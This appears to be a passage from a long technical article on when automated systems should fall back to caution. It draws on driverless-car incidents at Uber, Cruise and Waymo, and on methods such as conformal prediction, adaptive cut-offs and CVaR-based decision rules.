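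Sepsis records have a similar gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified cases partly by doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an untreated patient could not count as a missed case. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. To find out whether a cut-off prevents or causes deaths, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients under different cut-offs, and none of these studies did that.

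## Incidents with driverless cars

When a driverless car causes harm on a public road, investigators often publish a second-by-second account of what its software did. These accounts can show that a failure mechanism occurs outside simulations, but not how often, because they cover only cases that went wrong and nobody investigates the stops that prevented a crash. Companies also keep their code secret, so readers can usually only infer whether the software compared an uncertainty score with a cut-off. Some well-known incidents were caused by something other than a cut-off.

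### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
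|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

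Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object that had not yet moved, and never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Unlike many classifiers, the software had a class for unknown objects, but it treated everything in that class as stationary, so classifying her as unknown did not make the car slow down.

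With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. According to the NTSB, its response then depended on a fixed braking limit and a fixed delay. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or a sufficiently sudden change in braking. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If braking within the limit could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car would brake as hard as the limit allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

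Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although that count does not show how often needless braking was to blame. The rule treated every emergency alike, whether waiting risked a dented bumper or a death. The car would also brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, so it responded most weakly to the worst emergencies. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full strength at once, but Uber's separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented that.

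The Tempe crash is good evidence that a single fixed rule can be badly wrong when the consequences of acting and of waiting vary, but much weaker evidence that models are confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. The software misjudged the woman's path for more than four seconds, but the NTSB does not report an uncertainty score, and the changing classifications give little sign of confidence. A monitor that compared successive classifications might have raised an alarm several seconds earlier, even if each one looked certain by itself.

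The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the two numbers, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on and its sensors working ideally, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber later left Volvo's system on during tests, changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, phased out the delay, and let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

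### A pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side-impact collision. The car then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. This severely injured her, but she survived.

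In this case the car's fallback, pulling over, did harm. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another one. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the next month, explaining to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was, for example if a person was lying on the ground in its path.

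Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent reported that the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Critics of fixed cut-offs recommend systems that pick a fallback according to the situation, but such systems need accurate information about that situation. In this case, the errors that made a fallback necessary also led the software to pick the wrong one.

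No uncertainty cut-off is documented in this case. According to Cruise's recall, a collision detector triggered the pullover. An uncertainty cut-off might even have helped, if the software had been unsure what the car had hit and had responded by keeping it stopped. The case shows that a fallback, whatever triggers it, can be dangerous in the situation where it is used.

The Cruise crash also shows why company accounts need checking. Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it had dragged her. Anyone relying on that account would have concluded that the fallback had worked. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that the omission was part of the reason.

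### A queue for remote staff

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city stood still when they needed to move. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

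According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, the first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and staff took longer to answer, so some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help.

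Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Each request may well have been reasonable for the car that sent it, but problems arose because hundreds of cars shared one pool of staff.

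An invented example shows how quickly such a pool can be overwhelmed. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every five minutes of driving, and 20 remote workers spend 30 seconds on each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in five, they make at most 32 requests a minute and rarely wait long. If they ask at three in ten, they make up to 48 a minute, and the queue grows until the average wait is more than three minutes. If they ask at every signal, the wait reaches 15 minutes and three quarters of the cars are stopped at any moment. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests. Waymo's real figures are unknown. At a city hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded that the company declined to disclose how many remote workers it had for each car.

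As with the drone fleet landing at dusk, one rule was triggered across the whole fleet at once. Once the staff were busy, each new request made all the others wait longer.

In its filing, Waymo explained the waiting as a cautious way to handle uncertainty at a junction, so there is documentation that uncertainty triggered the fallback. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. It is plausible, but not documented, that the software compares a score with a fixed number. It is also unclear whether the blackout raised the cars' uncertainty scores. Each dark signal may have been as likely to produce a request as before, and there may just have been many more of them. Both explanations would produce the same queue, but lowering the scores would be the right remedy only if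 the blackout had raised them.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have worsened the delays caused by the staff shortage. He also notes that some cars were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

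*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three occasions on which the waiting Waymo cars hindered the fire department. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo to have the car removed was still on hold at least eight minutes later. In all, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was therefore overloaded, as were the staff who were supposed to keep the cars from getting stuck.

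City officials counted 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They consider the 42 an undercount because their staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo warns that the 1,593 stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but many cars may have done so only because somebody finally confirmed that it was safe, so the figure doesn't show that they could have managed without help.

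Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as without power, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In effect, the rule now depends on conditions across the city as well as on what each car detects.

### Recalls and restrictions in 2026

Most of Waymo's problems in 2026 were the opposite: cars kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed out. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The fault was in how the car responded to the hazard it had detected, not a confident error that a monitor missed. Similarly, the language models classified a request correctly and then failed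 to choose the fallback. The defect affected only faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous. That could be why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, but Waymo has not given a reason.

A second recall is closer to a confident error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo gave two possible causes, which may have occurred together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the first case, a model may have been wrong about an unusual scene with too little uncertainty to trigger a fallback, while in the second the car may have recognised the cones but misjudged the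 relative risks. The report does not mention an uncertainty score, so neither explanation establishes that an error passed a cut-off.

Waymo's software update improved the recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone, which is a milder response to doubt than stopping in a freeway lane. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again. Days later, three of its cars entered a coned-off section of Highway 101 near Burlingame.

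The California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It also cited a car that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then paused freeway driving everywhere else it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

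On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, both covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the other, which concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A similar recall in December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. In the hand-signal and school-bus cases, the car reached a safe state but left it too early.

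The blackout and the recalls over hand signals and school buses show how hard it is to choose a single level of caution for junctions. After the blackout, Waymo wanted its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". But police officers often direct traffic by hand when the lights are out, and a decisive car may then be more dangerous than a cautious one. It is unknown whether the changes made after the blackout contributed to the November recall.

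Cars also continued to get stuck. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a video from May 2026 in which two Waymo cars stand at a working traffic light through ten green phases. The woman filming behind them waited 50 minutes and eventually called the police. The video shows how a long stop affects other road users but not why the cars stopped, since a lost connection or a mechanical fault would look the same as a stop triggered by an uncertainty cut-off.

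After both the flood and the construction-zone incidents, the first remedy was to restrict where and when the cars could drive. Waymo kept them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and the freeway restrictions kept them off the roads where they had entered closed lanes. Unlike a cut-off, these restrictions do not rely on a car detecting that its model is unreliable, but somebody must identify the danger in advance. They also prevent much driving that would have been safe.

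### The overall crash record

Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully driverless travel by December 2025 and says that its cars reduce crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. This is the company's own assessment, but it is compatible with the incidents described here. A crash rate is an average dominated by ordinary driving, so a rule could work very badly in every power cut and hardly affect it. Even if all 829 cars in the blackout area had driven at 10 mph for the full 11 hours, they would have covered about 91,000 miles, less than a thousandth of the total.

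Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm from the blackout, because delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes or keeping a dispatcher on hold does not count as a crash. But nobody counts the times a car avoided hitting someone by stopping when it was unsure, so judging a cut-off only by the incidents it causes is as misleading as judging it only by the average crash rate.

The figures from San Francisco do not show the rule's false-alarm rate. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not give that rate, because many of the stops had other causes, and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing would be counted in both figures. An estimate would require the number of requests for confirmation and the share of them in which the car's own plan was already safe, and Waymo's filing gives neither.

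## Cut-offs that are adjusted during use

After the blackout, Waymo changed how its cars treat dark traffic signals, and the London researchers tightened their breast-screening cut-offs after two weeks of live images. In both cases somebody had to notice the problem first, but statistical methods can make some of these changes automatically. Of the alternatives to a fixed cut-off, this one changes the system least, because it still compares a score with a cut-off and adjusts only the cut-off. Most such methods start from conformal calibration, which sets a cut-off once, using held-out cases.

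### From held-out cases to a prediction set

Suppose the drone's designers have 99 labelled images that they didn't use in training. They score each image by subtracting the probability the model gave to the right class from 1. They then sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7, as the cut-off. (With *n* images and a permitted error rate α, the position to take is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.) In flight, the drone forms a prediction set from every class with a probability of at least 0.3 (a score of at most 0.7). The drone flies on if the set contains only open air and lands if it contains both tree and wire.

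*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new image is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right class. Unlike Chow's rule, this argument doesn't need accurate probabilities, although a poor model produces larger sets.

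The permitted miss rate, the share of sets allowed to leave out the right answer, is an average over all images, so sets for clear skies might miss 1% of the time and sets for wires 40%. Hullman and colleagues warn that people often misread the rate as applying to the case in front of them. The rate also differs from the selective error, which is the share of wrong answers among those the drone acts on. If 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right class, the miss rate is 10%, but if the drone acts only on the 600 sets that contain a single class and all 100 misses are among them, one in six of the answers it acts on is wrong.

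### Asking a person and switching to a fallback

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask a person. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the set may contain both, in which case the robot asks which to use. Ren and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

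"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule that uses the model's probabilities without correcting them. The simpler rule adds options until their total probability passes a set level, and it was tuned to pick the right plan as often as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
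| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans and asked less often than the simpler rule, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of sorting trials. In the kitchen, it completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan. When Ren and colleagues tried a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, the plans were right just as often, but the question rate rose to 86%. The extra questions took up people's time but kept the plans accurate, which is worthwhile as long as somebody is free to answer. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars often had to wait for someone to respond.

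The guarantee also requires that new tasks come from the same source as the 400 examples and that people answer correctly. The experiments were designed to meet both conditions, so they don't show what KnowNo would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrate when a system switches from its existing policy to a fallback. For each case, they estimate how much the fallback would reduce the chance of a seriously bad outcome, and the system switches when this reduction reaches a cut-off. They prove that, if the true probabilities are known, a rule of this form changes the fewest decisions for a given limit on bad outcomes. The estimate includes the fallback's own risk, so a drone whose fallback is to land would have less reason to do so above a busy road than above a field.

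One test of the method used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. Doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 carries a penalty of 10, and ordering more tests for a healthy patient carries a penalty of 6. If a bad outcome is defined as a penalty of 7 or more, ordering tests is always safe. In that case, the calibrated rule cut bad outcomes from 4% to 2% by ordering tests in 6% of cases. If a bad outcome is defined as a penalty of 4 or more, no action is safe for every patient. In that case, starting from a different policy, the rule cut bad outcomes from 18% to 10% by changing 9% of decisions. Switching decisions at random required changing 22% of them to achieve the same reduction.

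Both results come from random splits of one image database, so the calibration and test images were exchangeable. A hospital with a new X-ray machine could not assume that its images were exchangeable with the calibration images. Like KnowNo, this system keeps its cut-off fixed after calibration.

### When the new cases differ from the old

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how far the miss rate can rise when exchangeability fails. Let *d*ᵢ measure how much the source of held-out case *i* differs from the source of the new case. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Designers may give each held-out case a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If the cases are independent, the miss rate exceeds its target by at most

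2 × (*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + 1).

Ordinary conformal calibration gives every case a weight of 1. When conditions drift, it makes sense to give recent cases more weight, for example by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. If the data distribution then shifts by at most 0.0001 per case, the miss rate rises by at most two percentage points. After a sudden change, the upper bound on this rise is 37 points at 100 cases and 5 points at 300 cases, so it gives almost no guarantee just after the change.

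Barber and colleagues tried these weights on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s. Each prediction set was a range of values, and the target was for 90% of the ranges to contain the true figure. The unweighted method reached 85.2%, and the weighted method reached 89.0% with slightly wider ranges. When the researchers shuffled the readings into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the unweighted method reached 89.9%, so the drift caused the shortfall.

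The bound is a problem for safety work because it adds to the target miss rate instead of multiplying it. If designers permit one miss in 1,000, a drift that raises the miss rate by two percentage points could result in 21 in 1,000. The bound also does not help with a new case that is nothing like the old ones. If the drone's model gives a 97% probability that a crane is open air, the prediction set contains only open air.

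Designers can do better if they know exactly how the mix of inputs has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each held-out case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such inputs are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. Suppose the drone's held-out images were 80% daylight and 20% dusk, and its new route has equal shares of each. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each dusk image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

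This weighting restores the guarantee if the ratio is accurate and the right answer for any given image hasn't changed. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that it also makes the calibration less reliable, because a few images now carry much of the weight. By the usual rule of thumb, 100 images weighted in this way calibrate about as reliably as 64 equally weighted ones. The method can't work if the designers collected no dusk images, because there are none to give more weight to.

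### Adjusting the level after each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift. Their rule watches for misses and changes the permitted error rate, or level, that goes into the conformal calculation:

next level = present level + step size × (target − latest error),

where the latest error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A lower level gives larger sets, so the drone lands more often.

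With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, one miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, to 0.055. A second miss lowers it to 0.010, and a third to −0.035. When the level is below zero, the set contains every class, so the drone accepts no answer and lands. Such a set can't miss, so each further image raises the level by 0.005, and after seven images the level is back at zero.

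This recovery doesn't depend on whether the model has recovered. Suppose that dusk makes the model so bad that every set short of the full one misses. After the first seven landings, the drone tries again, misses, and drops to −0.045. It then needs nine more images to get back to zero, where it tries and misses again. It goes on missing once in every ten images for as long as dusk lasts, which is exactly the target rate. (A real drone that has landed would have to keep its camera and software running for the level to rise at all.)

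Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any data, the average miss rate after *T* inputs is within 19/*T* of the target with these settings. It could still be 29% after 100 inputs, and at most 11.9% after 1,000. They used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments because large steps make the level fluctuate. The bound is then 181/*T*, which allows a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 inputs. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. The method also becomes more cautious only after misses have occurred.

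In practice, the rule can perform much better than its bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès forecast ranges for the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. The version with a fixed level clearly failed on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adjusted version stayed close to 90% on all 12. It also stayed close to 90% on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, arranged by time zone. The fixed version did badly there each time the count moved to a new zone. In both tests, though, the true answer arrived before the next forecast, and misses caused no harm.

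### Adjusting a robot's caution

A prediction set can grow because of errors that don't matter, such as a wrong forecast for a pedestrian on the far side of a square. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the prediction set and adjusts the robot's behaviour directly. Its rule has the same form, but it changes a number that sets how boldly the robot acts, using the loss from the robot's latest decision instead of the latest miss. The paper proves that the average loss settles at or below the target, provided that some cautious setting brings losses down within a known number of steps. Designers have to establish that such a setting exists, and it may not exist for a drone with nowhere to land.

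They simulated a robot crossing a busy square, using pedestrian movements from a real video.

| Planner | Crossing time | Closest approach | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Most cautious | Never arrived | 2.3 m | 6.3 m | No |
| Prediction sets, fixed level | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | 5.2 m | Yes |
| Prediction sets, adjusted level | 24.7–26.7 s | 0.8 m | 4.6–4.8 m | Yes |
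| Adjusted caution, smallest step | 20.0 s | 0.6 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Adjusted caution, larger steps | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.1–1.3 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |

Adjusting the robot's caution directly was faster than adjusting prediction sets, and with large enough steps it was also safer. When the prediction sets grew too large, the robot stood still, and people sometimes ran into it. Some of these collisions are an artefact of the simulation, because recorded pedestrians can't step around a simulated robot.

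The average distances are more worrying, because every planner met the target of staying at least two metres from the nearest person on average, including the one that ignored people and hit somebody. The guarantee therefore did not protect against collisions. The adjusted robot avoided them because each adjustment was large enough for it to react in time, and Lekeufack and colleagues found a large enough size by trying several on a single video.

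### Late and missing results

All these updates depend on knowing how the last decision turned out. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that results often arrive late or in batches. Suppose the drone receives the results for ten images at once, and every set missed. It has then made ten errors, whereas immediate feedback would have stopped it after three. The ten updates lower the level from 0.1 to −0.35, and it takes 70 more images to return to zero. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this kind of overshoot. For predictions made together, its method averages the results into a single step. That would avoid the overshoot by leaving the drone's level at 0.055, but ten misses would make the drone no more cautious than one.

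Guarantees exist for late feedback, but they weaken as the delay grows. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the terms of the guarantee that depend on the step size grow tenfold if results can be ten rounds late. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles a delay by running several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each receives the result of its last case before it acts again, but each copy then learns from only a fraction of the cases.

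Some feedback never reaches the system. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that lose some feedback because they can't keep track of every pending prediction. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study systems that learn the right answer only if it was in their set of candidate answers. For example, a user can pick out the right document only if it is in the list on the screen. Their method assumes that all cases come from one stable source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

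A hospital is in a harder position because it may not find out that it has missed a cancer. Many missed cancers come to light only after more than a year, as in the Swedish screening data. A rule that counted a result as correct if the woman had no diagnosis after a year would relax the cut-off while the missed cancers grew.

### Accidents that happen once

The rule of Gibbs and Candès pushes the miss rate towards the target from below as well as from above. After each image without a miss, the level rises and the sets tend to shrink. From a level of 0.1, a run of 181 images without a miss takes the level above 1, where the set is empty and a miss is certain. The robot in *Conformal Decision Theory* also takes more risks whenever its losses are below the target. That is sensible if the losses do little harm, as in another simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, where a factory robot picked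 items off a conveyor belt and the rule adjusted the belt's speed so that about 5% of grasps failed. It would be unacceptable in a car if the losses were collisions with pedestrians, because the car would speed up until collisions reached the target rate.

One way round this is to learn from near misses, which are more frequent than crashes and do no harm. Another is to respond to conditions before anything goes wrong. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does both in a driving simulator. A learned policy proposes each action, and a safety controller estimates its cost, mainly from how close it brings the car to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The controller blocks the action if the cost exceeds

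(remaining budget / remaining steps) × traffic factor.

The cut-off is the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, multiplied by a traffic factor. The budget is the total cost allowed for the trip. The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the cut-off starts at 0.1 in light traffic. If the car uses 6 of the budget in the first 50 steps, the cut-off falls to 4/50 = 0.08, and dense traffic with a factor of 0.5 halves that to 0.04. But if the car uses none of the budget in the first 90 steps, the cut-off rises to 10/10 = 1, ten times its starting value, even though a quiet start doesn't make a close pass at the end any safer.

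Across four driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the controller reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy compared it only with the same policy running without protection. A controller with a well-chosen fixed cut-off might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the adjustment helped.

The detailed results for the merging task also suggest a copying error in at least one measure. The unprotected policy's collision rates at the three higher levels of change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and its minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, with identical standard deviations. Two measures this different should not share their digits.

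Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes that at least one available action always has a loss below the cut-off. If a car has an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind, braking and continuing may both have losses above the cut-off, and tightening it doesn't give the car another option.

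## Choosing actions by their risk

When the uncertainty of every available action exceeds the cut-off, the system still has to choose one. A risk-sensitive policy gives each action a value that reflects its bad outcomes as well as its average outcome, and picks the action with the best value. It values braking or landing in the same way as the other actions, so uncertainty can change the choice gradually, for example from full speed to a lower speed, without triggering a separate fallback.

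### The average of the worst outcomes

Suppose a car can proceed or slow down. If it proceeds, it will collide with probability 0.02, for a loss of 100, and otherwise there is no loss. Slowing down always results in a loss of 3. The average loss is 2 for proceeding and 3 for slowing down, so a car that minimises the average loss will proceed.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Take the worst tenth. If the car proceeds 1,000 times, the worst 100 outcomes consist of 20 collisions and 80 uneventful trips, with an average cost of 20. The worst tenth of outcomes from slowing down still costs 3, so a car that minimises this CVaR will slow down. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) dates the modern form of the measure to the early 2000s and notes that it is also known as expected shortfall. For a cost *X* and a worst fraction β,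 *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) defines it as

CVaR = the minimum over *z* of *z* + E[max(0, *X* − *z*)] / β.

For proceeding, the minimum is at *z* = 0, which gives 2/0.1 = 20. β determines how cautious the car is. With β = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. In this example, the car slows down for any β below 2/3, and at β = 0.02 or less the CVaR of proceeding is 100, the worst possible cost.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes CVaR as measuring "how bad is bad" and contrasts it with value at risk, the cost that only the worst fraction of outcomes exceeds. If that fraction is a tenth, the value at risk of proceeding is 0, because 98% of trips have no cost, and it would still be 0 if a collision had a cost of a million.

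With two actions and constant costs, minimising CVaR is equivalent to using a stricter fixed cut-off. Minimising the average cost means slowing down when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.03, and minimising CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes lowers that threshold to 0.003. CVaR and a fixed cut-off differ when the fallback is also risky. Suppose a lorry is close behind, so that slowing down has a 3% chance of a collision costing 100 and otherwise costs 3. The CVaR of slowing down is then (0.03 × 100 + 0.07 × 3) / 0.1, or about 32, and the car should proceed. This requires no change to a cut-off, provided the car detects the lorry.

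### The worst case in a prediction set

CVaR requires a probability for every outcome. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study what to do with only a prediction set, which contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Their max-min rule finds each action's worst result within the set and picks the action whose worst result is best. They tested it on chest X-rays, using these values for each action (higher is better):

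| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only "normal", the rule recommends no action. If it contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst values of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule recommends more tests, the action with the highest worst value. A rule that maximises the average value could recommend no action instead. If the model gives "normal" a probability of 70% and "COVID-19" 30%, no action is worth 7 on average and more tests 5.2.

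Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets are sufficient for a cautious decision-maker who wants to guarantee a minimum value for each patient, have the guarantee hold for at least a share 1 − α of patients, and make the guarantees as high as possible on average. The best policy can always be expressed as the max-min rule applied to some choice of prediction sets. To construct these sets, take the best policy and put into each patient's set every diagnosis for which the policy's action delivers at least the guaranteed value. The set then contains the true diagnosis whenever the policy's guarantee holds, and the max-min action guarantees at least as much. Conversely, whenever a set contains the true diagnosis, the max-min action delivers at least its worst value in that set.

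The prediction sets must be designed for choosing actions. The paper's method, Risk-Averse Calibration, leaves out unlikely diagnoses where doing so most raises the value it can guarantee, up to its allowed share of misses. It still calibrates a single number on held-out cases, and its guarantee assumes exchangeability. In the X-ray test, the rule that maximised average value took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to under 10%, while average value fell by less than 5%.

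However, the promise puts no limit on the harm when the set misses the truth. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by minimising the average loss in the worst case that the set's guarantee allows. In that case, the worst outcome inside the set has probability 1 − α and the worst outcome outside it has probability α. An action's score is therefore

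worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose the car's prediction set contains only "clear road" and α is 0.05. The max-min rule compares a loss of 0 with a loss of 3 and proceeds. Under the new rule, proceeding scores 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the car slows down.

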